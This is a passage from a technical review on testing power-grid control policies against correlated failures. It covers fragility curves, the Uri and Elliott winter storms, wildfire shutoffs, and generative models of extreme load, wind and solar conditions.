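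A line goes out if any of its towers falls. If a line has 100 such towers with independent strengths and the same gust hits them all, the probability of losing the line is

$$1-(1-0.0035)^{100} \approx 30\%$$

But towers on one line often have the same design, age and exposure to corrosion, so if one is weaker than the curve assumes, the others probably are too. Let ρ be the share of the variation in (log) strength that all the towers have in common. Averaging over that common part, z, gives

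$$P_{\text{line}} = \int \varphi(z)\left[1-\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{a-\sqrt{\rho}\,z}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)\right)^{100}\right]dz$$

where φ is the normal density and a is −2.695. The table also shows the chance of losing two such lines when the towers on both share the same common part.

| Variation in common | One tower | One line | Both lines | Both lines, by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
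| None | 0.35% | 30% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Half | 0.35% | 12% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| All | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.0012% |

Every row uses the same tower curve, but the probability of losing a single line varies by a factor of 84 across the rows. Shared errors make that loss less likely, because weak towers are concentrated in fewer lines, but they also make lines more likely to fail together. When half the variation is shared, each line has a 12% chance of failing, and a tester who treats the lines as independent will underestimate the probability of a double outage by more than a factor of five.

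If gusts are 10% stronger than forecast everywhere, the effect is the same as if every tower were about 9% weaker.

### Where the curves come from

Serrano-Fontova, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Comparison of the Fragility Curves*, distinguish curves based on expert judgement, observations, structural analysis, and combinations of these. They warn that a resilience study's results may vary significantly with the method used to derive its curves.

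Outage records include causes that a structural model may leave out, such as falling trees. But they contain few extreme events, and *Fragility Modeling of Power Grid Infrastructure for Addressing Climate Change Risks* (Karagiannakis, Panteli and Argyroudis, 2025) notes that the available data are mostly from low hazard intensities. Even a set of 12,000 wind-related faults on British distribution networks, which carry power at lower voltage to customers, consists mostly of line failures rather than tower collapses.

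Extrapolating from such data is risky. Suppose we estimate from the records that a tower has a 0.026% probability of failing at 30 metres per second. Curves with a β of 0.15 and 0.3 can both pass through that point, but at 45 metres per second they give failure probabilities of 22% and 1.7% respectively. More records of ordinary gales would help only if they covered a wide enough range of speeds to determine β, and the lognormal shape would still be an assumption.

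Structural models can simulate any wind speed, and their curves are less scattered than those from records. But each model describes particular towers, so the curves aren't necessarily more accurate for a whole grid. Karagiannakis and colleagues cite one analysis in which a tower collapses at a wind speed of 24 metres per second in rain of 240 millimetres an hour, and another in which a different tower collapses at more than 42 in the same rain. They also cite an estimate that corrosion can reduce a tower's wind resistance by up to 20% over 25 years. Lowering w₀ by 20%, from 60 to 48 metres per second, would raise the failure probability in the 35-metre-per-second gust from 0.35% to 5.7%.

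The methods give conflicting results about which part of a line is weaker. Past incidents and one structural study suggest that towers fail before conductors. Curves based on outage data and expert judgement, including those of Panteli and Mancarella, show conductors as more fragile, possibly because the data include lines hit by trees. Most tower studies also model only complete collapse, so they leave out lines that trip without lasting damage. Nobody can settle these differences for a particular grid without better data, so a tester should run the controller with several plausible curves and report how much its failure rate changes.

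### Hurricanes

For a hurricane, the tester also needs a track. A wind-field model then gives the speed at each line from the storm's position, size and strength. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Dependent Sampling of Component Failures for Power System Preventive Control*, simulated Hurricane Harvey crossing a synthetic Texas grid with 1,551 buses and 2,749 lines. They calculated how forecast errors in the storm's parameters make wind errors at different places rise and fall together:

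$$\text{Cov}(\ln w_i, \ln w_j) = \sum_k s_{ik}\,s_{jk}\,\sigma_k^2$$

Here s_ik is the sensitivity of the log wind speed at place i to parameter k, and σ_k is the forecast error in that parameter. If a larger storm makes both places windier, uncertainty about its size adds to their covariance. If moving the track west strengthens the wind at one place and weakens it at the other, uncertainty about the track reduces the covariance.

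They drew 10,000 scenarios with these correlations and 10,000 with independent failures. Each line's failure probability and the average number of failed lines were nearly the same in both sets, but the correlated set had a heavier tail, with more scenarios in which many lines failed at once. The extra computation took less than 25 seconds. The heavier tail follows from the assumed forecast errors, so it isn't independent evidence about real hurricanes. The comparison does show that a model can match the expected number of failures, a common check on fragility curves, and still seriously underestimate the worst cases.

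Time steps can cause the opposite error. If a gust of 35 metres per second lasts six hours and the simulator randomly redraws whether each tower fails every hour, the 100-tower line's failure probability rises from 30% to 88%. But a tower that survives the first hour should usually survive the next at the same wind speed. Li and colleagues describe how to avoid this error by keeping the same random number for each component throughout the storm. They didn't do this in their own scenarios, so their failure counts may be too high.

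Hurricanes also flood substations, which can disconnect every line that meets there. Some damage models assume that water above a certain level destroys all the equipment, whereas the American HAZUS model, which Karagiannakis and colleagues review, puts damage at about 7% in 1.2 metres of water and 15% in 3 metres. The tester needs a rule for deciding whether a partly damaged substation still works, since losing one essential control panel could be enough to shut it down.

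Repairs take far longer than the outages in the competitions, where the 2020 opponent's attacks lasted four hours. A month after Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, crews had restored only 20% of the transmission lines, and full restoration took more than a year. Repair times also depend on one another because crews are limited. If ten lines each need two days of work and there are three crews, the last line returns after eight days, but a simulator that draws repair times independently could return all ten after two. *An Integrated Two-Stage Deep-Learning Tool for Rapid Post-Hurricane Damage Identification* (2026) describes a model that predicts which lines are damaged and then a repair schedule, including crews, trucks and poles. It uses 1,700 synthetic cases on a 9,500-node grid. A tester could use such a schedule to estimate how long the controller must run a weakened grid.

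### Ice storms

Ice makes a line heavier and widens the surface that faces the wind. A layer 15 millimetres thick on a conductor 30 millimetres across adds about 1.9 kilograms per metre and doubles the width. At 30 millimetres of ice, the added weight is about 5.1 kilograms per metre and the width has tripled. Engineers use a fragility surface, which gives the failure probability for each combination of ice thickness and wind speed, because a curve based on wind speed alone can't represent these effects. Towers and conductors are also considerably more fragile when the wind blows across an iced line than along it.

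In a 2018 study of ice disasters on transmission systems, summarised by Karagiannakis and colleagues, Lu and colleagues divided the region into cells to follow the storm's path in detail. They used an exponential fragility curve with a threshold of 15 millimetres of ice and estimated the probability of system failure by Monte Carlo simulation. Their method also accounts for how long the storm lasts, because ice accumulates. Redrawing failures at every time step is more defensible here than in a steady wind, as long as the ice load is increasing.

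The weather input is probably a larger source of error than the fragility surface. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) notes that a weather model may predict the general area of an icing event but underestimate or misplace the peak ice loads. If the model puts the peak over the wrong valley, the simulation will break the wrong lines even with a perfect fragility surface.

In 2005, wet snow and strong wind in Germany's Münsterland region brought down 82 high-voltage towers, some of them weakened by age. About 250,000 people lost power for four to six days. A falling tower can pull down its neighbours. Because the line is already out by then, this barely changes the chance of losing it, but it can greatly lengthen the repair.

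### Wildfire and deliberate shutoffs

A wildfire can disable a line without touching it, because smoke and ionised air can cause a short circuit between the conductors. Heat also reduces the power a line can safely carry. If the heat lowers the limit of each of the three identical lines from 120 to 90 MW, all three are overloaded at their usual 100 MW, even with no line out. A wildfire scenario should therefore lower line limits as well as remove lines.

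Power lines can also start fires. *Optimizing Battery and Line Undergrounding Investments for Transmission Systems* (2025) explains that wind and heat make faults more likely and help fires spread. Utilities therefore sometimes switch off risky lines in advance. In October 2019, a Californian utility cut off around 2.5 million people this way. Restoring power everywhere took over a month because crews had to inspect so much equipment. A tester can't draw such outages from a fragility curve, because the utility chooses them. *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk* (2025) treats the choice of which transmission lines to switch off as an optimisation that limits ignition risk while cutting off as little demand as possible.

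Raut, Zhao and Moreira (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, trained a controller that chooses which lines to open and close on distribution grids over 24 hours. In their simulator, a line in the fire area becomes much more likely to fail once its flow passes a threshold, so the controller's actions affect the outages it faces.

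In their extreme case, on a 138-bus grid, the threshold is 10% of a line's capacity and the maximum failure probability is 90%. They compared the controller with two fixed network layouts from an optimiser.

| Policy | Line failures per run | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 0.20 | $327,615 |
| Fixed layout, assumes risk rises steadily with flow | 1.14 | $396,996 |
| Fixed layout, ignores the effect of flow | 11.06 | $1,136,818 |

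The learned controller avoided most failures by cutting off four loads in advance, which reduced the flow through the fire area to almost zero. The comparison favours it, though, because it trained on the same failure model that generated the test, while the optimiser used the wrong one or ignored flow. Both rival layouts also stayed fixed all day. Knowing the true failure curve is valuable, but a utility doesn't know it. A harder test would train the controller on one curve and run it on another.

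On a 54-bus grid with intermediate thresholds, the learned controller's average cost was 8–11% lower than that of the better fixed layout, with a similar number of failures. But its costs varied about ten times as much between runs, so its worst days may well have been more expensive. The costs are also hard to interpret because the listed penalty for unserved energy equals the price of supplying it, $10 per megawatt-hour, so keeping customers connected would do little to lower the controller's costs. The listed penalty may be a misprint, since one baseline's costs look too high for it. In the 138-bus test, the penalty was ten times the energy price.

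Raut and colleagues also cite an earlier deep reinforcement learning system that adjusts generators and switches lines on a transmission grid as a wildfire advances. That system treats the fire as outside the operator's control, so the tester can draw all the outages before the run. Outages can't be drawn in advance when a line's failure probability depends on its flow. The tester can instead draw a random number in advance for each line and time step, and fail the line if the number is below its failure probability at the current flow. Every controller then gets the same random numbers, but one that keeps flows low in the fire area loses fewer lines.

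## Generators that failed together in the winter storms of 2021 and 2022

Two recent American winter storms, Uri and Elliott, harmed the grid mainly by disabling generators, although ice and wind also bring down lines. During Uri, in February 2021, so many power stations in Texas failed that operators cut off 20,000 MW of demand to prevent a complete blackout. During Elliott, in December 2022, generators failed across the eastern United States, and neighbouring grids that normally help one another had little power to spare. Tests cannot reproduce either event by removing one generator at a time, and will almost never do so by drawing generator failures independently.

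### What failed

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, jointly investigated both storms. The figures below come from their two reports, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) and *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023).

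| | Uri | Elliott |
|---|---|---|
| Generating units affected | 1,045 | 1,702 |
| Outages, cuts in output and failed starts | 4,124 | 3,565 |
| Most unplanned losses at one time | 65,622 MW | 90,500 MW |
| Demand cut off by operators | 23,418 MW | over 5,400 MW |
| Share due to freezing | 44% | 31% |
| Share due to fuel supply | 31% | 24% |
| Share due to mechanical or electrical trouble | 21% | 41% |

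The shares are of incidents, not megawatts, and the demand figures add up different operators' worst moments, which did not all coincide. Both inquiries found that the mechanical and electrical failures became more common as the temperature fell.

Many of the frozen parts were small, such as sensing lines, the thin tubes of water through which power stations measure pressure. When the water freezes, the instrument gives a false reading and the plant may shut itself down, as a Texas coal unit did while producing 577 MW. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting instruments and wind-turbine blades from ice could have cut the capacity suffering outages in Texas by 67%. About 81% of freezing failures in Uri, and over 75% in Elliott, happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit. A scenario generator that fails a plant only below its design temperature would therefore miss most of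 these failures.

The fuel supply linked plants that shared no equipment. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half during Uri as wells froze and gas facilities lost electricity. Grid operators cut power to some of these facilities when they shed load, and most of the gas facilities that the inquiry surveyed were not on the list of customers to protect from such cuts. The inquiry could not separate these cuts from outages caused by the weather.

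Elliott also showed that help from neighbours is not independent of problems on a utility's own grid. On 23 December, two Kentucky utilities lost a 400 MW import from PJM at 4:29 p.m. They got emergency power from the Tennessee Valley Authority instead, but lost that too by 6 p.m. and had to cut off more than 300 MW of demand.

### What independent outages would have predicted

Suppose a grid has 100 equal units, each out of service 5% of the time independently of the others. On average, five are out. The probability that at least 30 are out is

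$$\sum_{k=30}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{100-k} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{-16}$$

or about one hour in 130 billion years.

The model can be extended with a cold state that covers 1% of hours and raises every unit's outage rate. Units still fail independently within that state. The outage rate in other hours is slightly lower, to keep the overall average at 5%.

| Outage rate in the cold | Chance of losing 30 or more in a cold hour | How often overall |
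|---|---|---|
| 5% (no effect) | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | One hour in 130 billion years |
| 10% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | One hour in 470,000 years |
| 20% | 1.1% | One hour a year |
| 30% | 54% | 47 hours a year |

This is hard to see in ordinary statistics. With a 30% outage rate in the cold, the standard deviation of the number of units out rises only from 2.2 to 3.3, and the correlation between any two units is about 0.013. A tester checking pairs of units would probably dismiss a correlation that small.

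The independence assumption underestimates the chance of large losses even more on a larger grid, because independent failures average out. The 90,500 MW lost at once in Elliott was 13% of the winter resources that planners expected on the American part of the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that covers roughly the eastern half of the country. If that grid consisted of 2,000 equal units that failed independently, each with a 5% outage rate, an average of 100 would be out, with a standard deviation of just under 10. A 13% loss would be 260 units, more than 16 standard deviations above the average. The 5% is an assumption, but no plausible year-round rate would make such a loss likely if failures were independent.

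### Outage rates that depend on temperature

American planners usually calculate each generator's average availability over the past five years and apply it to every hour of the year they are planning for. Murphy, Sowell and Apt (2019), in *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events*, replaced that constant with a probability that changes every hour. They used PJM's records of 1,845 generators from 1995 to early 2018 and kept the 1,111 with enough failures to fit a model.

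Each generator is either fully available or at least partly out. If it is available now, the probability that it stays available for the next hour is

$$Q_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta X_t}}$$

where X contains the temperature, its square and the demand on the system, and β holds coefficients fitted to that generator. Temperatures above and below 18.3 °C have separate coefficients, so heat and cold can have different effects. A second equation of the same form gives the probability that a generator already out stays out. Generators in the same cold spell all become more likely to fail in the same hours, which makes their failures correlated.

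The model also makes outages persist, which the simple cold state above did not. If a unit has a 0.1% chance of failing and a 1.9% chance of recovering each hour, it is out 0.1/(0.1 + 1.9), or 5%, of the time. Suppose cold changes those chances to 0.6% and 1.4%. The chance that the unit is out then climbs towards 30%, but it reaches only about 15% after one day and 24% after three. A test that simulates only a few hours of severe cold would miss most of this increase.

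Murphy and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 2015 and simulated the fleet 5,000 times using actual temperatures and demand. For 2016 to 2018, the weekly median of the simulations had a correlation of 0.67 with the capacity actually lost, compared with 0.11 for the usual method. Gas and diesel units were especially unreliable in extreme cold, and nuclear units in extreme heat.

These are weekly averages, however, and a storm's worst hours can be much worse than the average for its week. The model's largest underestimates were for Hurricane Sandy and the 2014 polar vortex, when plants ran out of fuel. The model treats units as independent given the temperature and demand, so it cannot represent a pipeline that several of them share. *Modeling Dependent Outages of Electric Power Plants*, which covers Texas and the western grid, found strong evidence of fuel-related dependence between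 plants. A scenario generator probably needs to model both temperature and shared fuel supplies.

In *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent electric generator availability*, Murphy, Lavin and Apt (2020) call the unmodelled temperature dependence a substantial risk. They also found that PJM could buy less capacity if it set a separate target for each month, because it could then buy capacity for the months that need it. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, monthly or seasonal purchases could lower the reserve margin from the 26.6% that PJM bought for 2018–19 to 22.9%, saving $315 million a year. The researchers said they still had to account for long spells of extreme weather.

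### Whether winterisation weakened the link

Generators failed less during the severe cold of January 2024 and January 2025. FERC's *System Performance Review of the January 2024 Arctic Storms* (2024) suggests that better winter preparation, starting generators early and steadier gas supplies all helped. According to FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025), unplanned outages peaked at 71,022 MW in January 2025, and no operator had to shed load even though several grids set winter demand records. The 71,022 MW figure covers most of the eastern and Texas grids, a larger area than the 90,500 MW figure for Elliott does.

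But the weather in 2025 was also easier on the equipment. Freezing temperatures in Texas lasted 6.4 days on average during Uri and 1.7 days in the worst of the 2025 storms. Around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic, the sharpest 12-hour fall in temperature averaged about 20 °C during Elliott and 10 °C in 2025.

Generator failures are still correlated. A constant 5% outage rate would put about 35,000 MW out on the eastern grid and a few thousand more in Texas, but outages in 2025 peaked well above that. Measuring how much winterisation helped would require fitting a model like Murphy's to the years before and after, then comparing failure rates at the same temperature, wind and length of cold spell. Until that is done, testers should simulate storms with both the old and the improved rates.

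### Adding shared causes to a contingency set

There are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to lose 30 units out of 100, so nobody can list them all. A tester can list shared causes instead and add one contingency for each, which removes or reduces every unit that depends on it. Three kinds matter most here:

- **A gas pipeline.** The group is every plant it supplies. Output may fall over several hours, because gas already in the pipe keeps plants running for a while. Firm contracts don't justify leaving a plant out: Utility Dive reported that pipeline operators curtailed firm supplies to about 10,000 MW of the gas plants that failed in Elliott.
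- **A substation.** The controller loses generators together with the lines around them, so it has less power and fewer ways of moving it.
- **Identical firmware or protection settings.** Inverters, the electronics that connect solar, battery and many wind plants to the grid, may all disconnect at the same voltage or frequency if they run the same software. The inverter trips in Spain in April 2025 are a reason to include this group.

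The last group belongs in the simulator's propagation rules, because the state of the grid triggers it. Older power stations can also disconnect in response to the grid's state. In the early hours of 15 February 2021, the frequency of the Texas grid fell so low that operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 MW of generators from disconnecting automatically. A simulator that left out the settings for automatic disconnection would make a slow response look much safer than it was.

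To estimate probabilities as well as find failures, the tester needs to avoid counting the same outages twice. Let q be the probability that the shared cause is active, a the probability that it disables a given unit, and p the unit's outage rate from all other causes. The total outage rate is

$$1-(1-p)(1-qa)$$

A unit's historical outage rate of 5% already includes outages caused by gas shortages. If q is 1% and a is 80%, the tester should lower p to about 4.2% when adding the pipeline, so the total stays at 5%. Records rarely contain enough pipeline failures to estimate q well, so trying several values is worthwhile.

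NERC's transmission planning standard, TPL-001, treats most of these groups as extreme events. Its examples include losing a substation, every unit at a power station, or two power stations because a large gas pipeline fails. Planners must study the listed events they expect to be most severe. If a study shows a cascade, they must evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less harmful, but the standard doesn't require the grid to withstand it. Shared inverter firmware is not a named example, though planners can add events from operating experience. A controller could therefore meet every mandatory performance limit and still be unable to handle a pipeline failure.

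### Separating a controller's mistakes from a hopeless situation

A controller trained only on single-unit losses has always had spare generation available, so it learns to turn up the other plants. That does nothing when those plants are frozen, short of gas or already at full output. Load shedding may not be among the controller's actions. If it is, the controller may have learned never to use it, because a cheaper remedy was always available in training. Grid2Op normally ends a run when the first generator or customer load is disconnected, so a controller trained there never trains on what happens afterward.

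How often a controller acts also matters, because one that acts every five minutes could have made only one or two decisions in the nine minutes that the Texas operators had. More training could stop a controller from waiting too long to shed load, but it would not let the controller act more often or give it an action it lacks.

Suppose a grid of 100 units of 100 MW each has to supply 8,000 MW, and a storm disables 30 of them. At most 7,000 MW remains, so without imports someone must lose at least 1,000 MW. Suppose also that 500 MW of the remaining plant takes six hours to start. An operator who knew exactly what would fail would have started it the day before. The tester can compare three results:

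| Who runs the grid | Peak load shed |
|---|---|
| An ideal operator with every action and full knowledge of the outages | 1,000 MW |
| An ideal operator with only the controller's actions and information | 1,500 MW |
| The controller | 2,100 MW |

Of the 2,100 MW, 1,000 MW was unavoidable, 500 MW came from limits on the controller's information and permitted actions, and 600 MW came from the controller's errors. Only the 600 MW counts against the policy. The 500 MW is a reason to change those limits. Days before both Uri and Elliott, forecasters predicted severe cold, so a test that hides the weather forecast would artificially create much of the 500 MW.

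The first row is an optimisation like the one Cho and colleagues used for line outages, extended over time to include generators' starting and ramping. The second is harder to compute because the best decision under uncertainty can turn out badly in a particular storm, so results should be averages over many storms that looked alike when the controller had to decide. Exact answers often aren't necessary. If demand exceeds the remaining generation and possible imports, some load shedding is certain. If another policy with the same actions and information sheds less load on average, the controller's mistakes account for at least the difference.

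Scenarios in which some loss of load is unavoidable should stay in the test, because a controller can still make them worse. The Texas operators prevented a complete blackout but would have failed a test that required no loss of load. A better criterion would count only avoidable losses and add a heavy penalty for losing the whole grid. The simulator should also let load shedding interrupt the gas supply, so that a controller that cuts power to a gas compressor also loses the power plants that depend on it for fuel.

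## Generated load, wind and solar series that contain extremes

A cold spell raises demand and can leave wind farms idle while power stations are failing, so a winter test needs series of load, wind and solar output as well as a list of failed plants. Many controllers in RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network competitions trained on series from Chronix2Grid, RTE's open-source program. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition whose entrants received 32 years of such data for the 118-substation grid. With its documented settings, Chronix2Grid can produce a calm fortnight but hardly ever a cold week.

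### How Chronix2Grid builds a year

According to ChroniX2Grid's *Description of implemented models*, demand at each site follows

$$\text{load}_t = P_{\max}\, w_t\,(s_t + \sigma f_t)$$

where w is a fixed weekly pattern and s is a seasonal factor that falls from 1 in December to about 0.57 in June. The noise f represents temperature. To make it, the program draws independent normal random numbers on a coarse mesh of places and times and interpolates between them.

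In the documented example, σ is 0.06 and the draws are 400 minutes apart, so a week contains about 25 of them. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.06/√25, or 1.2% of normal December demand. The noise can easily raise demand by 10% for an hour, but a weekly average 6% above normal is five standard deviations above the mean, and demand would average at least that high in only about one week in 3.5 million.

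Wind output, leaving out a small extra noise term, is

$$\text{wind}_t = P_{\max}\left(1-e^{-x_t}\right), \qquad x_t = 0.1\exp\left[4p_t\,(0.3+\sigma_m f^m_t+\sigma_l f^l_t)+\sigma_s f^s_t\right]$$

Here p is another seasonal factor, also highest in December, and the three noises are drawn every five hours (s), every day (m) and every two weeks (l). In December, a wind farm produces 28% of its capacity when all three noises are zero, but only 3% when the daily and two-week noises are both two standard deviations low. The two-week noise makes long lulls possible.

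Load and wind have separate noise terms, so the formulas don't make a cold week more likely to be calm. Only the season links them, and it makes both highest in December. The solar example draws new cloud values every 20 minutes, so a day that stays dark throughout is also very unlikely.

The program then schedules the other power stations to meet the remaining demand at the lowest cost. If they can't meet it, the scheduling problem has no solution, so a shortage like the one in Texas in 2021 never appears in the finished series. Marchesini and colleagues therefore describe the data as realistic "under ideal conditions".

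A tester could space the temperature draws further apart and link them to the wind noise. The competition organisers may have used settings other than the documented ones. The program also reports how closely its output matches reference data, such as the French records that *ChroniX2Grid* (Marot, Megel and colleagues, 2020) used. But generating more years from the same formulas doesn't add weather that the formulas leave out.

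### Learning the patterns from records

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Model-Free Renewable Scenario Generation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced handwritten formulas with a pair of neural networks. They used data from 24 wind farms and 32 solar plants in Washington State. One network, the generator G, turns random noise Z into power series, and the other, the discriminator D, scores how real a series looks. The two train against each other on

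$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[D(X)] - \mathbb{E}[D(G(Z))]$$

where X is a real series. With limits on how sharply D can change, the largest gap in scores measures the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to reshape the generated distribution into the real one. Chen and colleagues chose this objective because the original one tends to make the generator repeat a single likely pattern.

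The generated series closely matched the real ones in the distribution of output, autocorrelation (how output at one moment relates to output later), the strength of cycles of different lengths, and the correlation between farms. The networks also reproduced windy days better than a Gaussian copula, an older statistical method.

These are good checks of ordinary variability. However, Chen and colleagues shuffled the days before setting aside 20% for validation, which put many validation days in the same spells of weather as training days. Their joint scenarios for all 24 farms were one day long, too short to contain a multi-day lull. Chronix2Grid's optional network of this type is similarly limited because it generates independent two-day blocks with no seasons. If 5% of blocks are calm, three blocks in a row will all be calm once in 8,000 tries on average.

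Later work found other weaknesses in adversarial networks. *Wind Power Scenario Generation based on the Generalized Dynamic Factor Model* (2025) reports that one such network matched the distribution of output at two neighbouring Australian wind farms but made them peak almost identically and at the same moment, whereas the real peaks were slightly offset. *Foundation Twins* (2026) warns that these networks can collapse on energy data and miss demand peaks.

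### Diffusion models and normalising flows

Diffusion models, which Mai and colleagues used to generate line outages by removing noise step by step, avoid the contest between two networks. In the version that Sun and Liu (2026), in *Diff2SP*, apply to wind, solar and load together, training mixes a real series ξ⁰ with random noise ε:

$$\xi^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,\xi^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon$$

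The share of noise grows with the step k, and a network learns to predict ε from the mixture by minimising the average squared error.

Because the training error is averaged over the whole record, one severe week in 20 years has about 0.1% of the influence on training. Sun and Liu point out that a model can match average demand and still miss rare peaks, which would mislead capacity planners. They add a penalty to the training objective for differences in the cost of the best decision.

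*Using Generative Models to Produce Realistic Populations of UK Windstorms* (2025) compared four adversarial and diffusion models with historical weather data. Two of the models reproduced the frequency of milder storms fairly well, but all four generated too few of the most severe ones.

Small biases can also distort how many extremes a generated series contains. *Assessing the risk of future Dunkelflaute events for Germany* (Strnad, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) trains a related model on weather from 1979 to 2024 and uses it to add local detail to climate simulations. It counts a *Dunkelflaute*, a spell with little wind or sun, whenever combined wind and solar output averages less than 6% of capacity over 48 hours, which is about 10 GW of Germany's 172 GW in 2024. Before bias correction, the generated output was too low in some regions, which would probably have produced too many such spells.

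A normalising flow transforms normally distributed noise z into a series x through steps that can all be reversed. It therefore gives an exact probability density for any series:

$$p(x) = \varphi(z)\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

where φ is the normal density and the determinant corrects for stretching. Adversarial networks provide no such density. In exchange, the need for reversible steps restricts the network's design.

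*Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model* (Brenner and Amin, 2026) fitted a flow to days of demand, wind and solar data from 20 zones in Texas, using as little as every second day of one year. The flow was tested on 2020, a year with extreme conditions. The worst days of 2020 were severe because high demand coincided with low renewable output, although demand stayed within its 2001–2010 range. The flow generated days of similar severity, with realistic patterns across zones.

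A rival method that altered recorded days to raise costs pushed demand to as much as 2.4 times the highest level of 2001–2010. With the half-year record, plans based on the flow cost $2.3–6.5 billion a year less under 2020 conditions than plans based on the rival method. With a five-year record, the saving shrank to $0.07–0.76 billion. The study tested investment plans, not controllers. Its flow could create new combinations of demand and wind, but it could not take any variable outside its recorded range, so it could not produce a record demand in any zone.

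### One-in-50-year weeks in a 20-year record

If a week of a given severity has a 2% chance of occurring in any year, independently of other years, a 20-year record contains 0.4 such weeks on average. The chance that it contains none is 67% (0.98²⁰), exactly one 27%, and two or more 6%. A tester would need 500 years of records to expect ten examples.

If a 20-year record contains no one-in-50-year week, the generator has to extrapolate to produce one. If the record contains one such week, a generator that copies the record's frequencies will produce such weeks about once every 20 years, two and a half times too often, and may do little more than reproduce that week with small changes. Five-minute readings from a hundred sites don't help much, because they all cover the same 20 years of weather.

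The record contains about 20 weeks at the one-in-a-year level and four at the one-in-five-year level. From these, a generative model can learn how demand rises with cold and how a wind lull spreads across a region, but it has to assume that the same relationships hold in more extreme weeks. That assumption can fail, for example because demand stops rising with cold once every electric heater is running at full power.

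### Methods that target the tail

The simplest method is to train a model on labelled data and then generate series with a chosen label. Chen and colleagues labelled days by average output, largest 30-minute change, forecast error or month, and could then request a very windy day. *SynEnergy* (2026) describes a diffusion model, FIDE, that instead takes the highest value in each block of time as an input. Labels work when the record has enough examples of each class, but it won't have enough examples of a one-in-50-year week. The tester also has to supply the probability of each label.

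Reweighted training counts severe weeks more heavily. If each of the 20 worst weeks in a record of 1,040 counts ten times, their share of the training weight rises from 1.9% to 16%. The generator should then produce such weeks about 8.5 times as often as they occur in the record, and the tester has to correct for this with importance weights. Reweighting makes better use of rare examples but encourages the network to memorise them.

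The tester can also keep the trained model and change how samples are drawn from it. Brenner and Amin sample costly days more often, then reweight them to match the flow's own probabilities. *Extreme Scenario Characterization for High Renewable Energy Penetrated Power Systems* (2025) describes a similar approach that uses a mixture of normal distributions.

Extreme-value models extrapolate each variable separately. Above a high threshold u, they replace the fitted distribution with a generalised Pareto distribution:

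$$P(X > x \mid X > u) = \left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ sets how quickly the probability falls. If the shape ξ is negative, the variable has an upper limit; if it is positive, the tail is heavy; and at zero the tail is exponential. With λ separate exceedances a year, the level exceeded once in T years on average is

$$x_T = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(\lambda T)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

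The 50-year return level is the demand exceeded on average once in 50 years. Suppose demand exceeds 60 GW in five separate cold spells a year and the scale parameter σ is 2 GW. The 50-year return level is then 67 GW if the shape parameter ξ is −0.2, 71 GW if ξ is zero, and 80 GW if ξ is 0.2. Twenty years of data would provide 100 exceedances, and an estimate of ξ from them would have a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large to confidently rule out any of the three values.

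A wide simulated range is still better than one with tails that are too thin. Carmona and Yang (2022), in *Joint Stochastic Model for Electric Load, Solar and Wind Power*, simulated one region's load for a February day in 2018 when demand was far above the forecast. The scenarios mostly covered the actual load when the model included heavy tails. When the model left out heavy tails, the actual load was far outside the simulated range.

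### Low wind and high demand together

A model that generates these series can match the tail of each variable's distribution and still combine the variables wrongly. Stationary high-pressure weather, for example, can bring extreme temperatures and still air at the same time. *R²Energy* (2026) describes Chinese data in which median wind output was 16% of capacity in normal periods and 10% in heatwaves.

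A copula describes how variables move together, separately from their individual distributions. It works with ranks, so U = 0.99 means that demand is higher than on 99% of days, and V = 0.99 means that the shortage of wind is worse than on 99% of days. Tail dependence is the chance that one variable is extreme when the other is, as the definition of "extreme" gets stricter:

$$\chi = \lim_{u\to 1} P(V>u \mid U>u)$$

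For a Gaussian copula, χ is zero unless the correlation is perfect. A t copula, which has heavier joint tails, has a positive χ. The next table gives the probability of an extreme wind shortage on a day of extremely high demand. Both copulas have a correlation parameter of 0.5, and the t copula has four degrees of freedom.

| Definition of "extreme" | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
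| Worst 5% of days | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26% |

In the last row, the two extremes coincide once in 2,700 years if they are independent, once in 50 years under the Gaussian copula and once in ten under the t copula. A 20-year record has only about seven days in the top 0.1% of demand. The Gaussian copula predicts a severe wind shortage on an average of 0.4 of those days, and the t copula on 1.9. Finding one such day, or none, would do little to show which copula is right, so a tester should run the controller with both.

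*Using extreme value theory for the estimation of risk metrics* (2019) fits the tail of demand minus wind directly, which avoids having to choose a copula. This suits a study of total supply, but a controller that switches lines also needs data on where the wind has dropped.

*Generative modelling of multivariate geometric extremes using normalising flows* (De Monte, Huser and colleagues, 2025) models extremes at several sites together. Wind speeds are rescaled so that every site has the same distribution, and each hour is then described by its distance from the centre and its direction. The direction gives which sites are windy or calm, and in what proportion. A normalising flow learns the distribution of directions, and an exponential tail extends the distances beyond those in the data.

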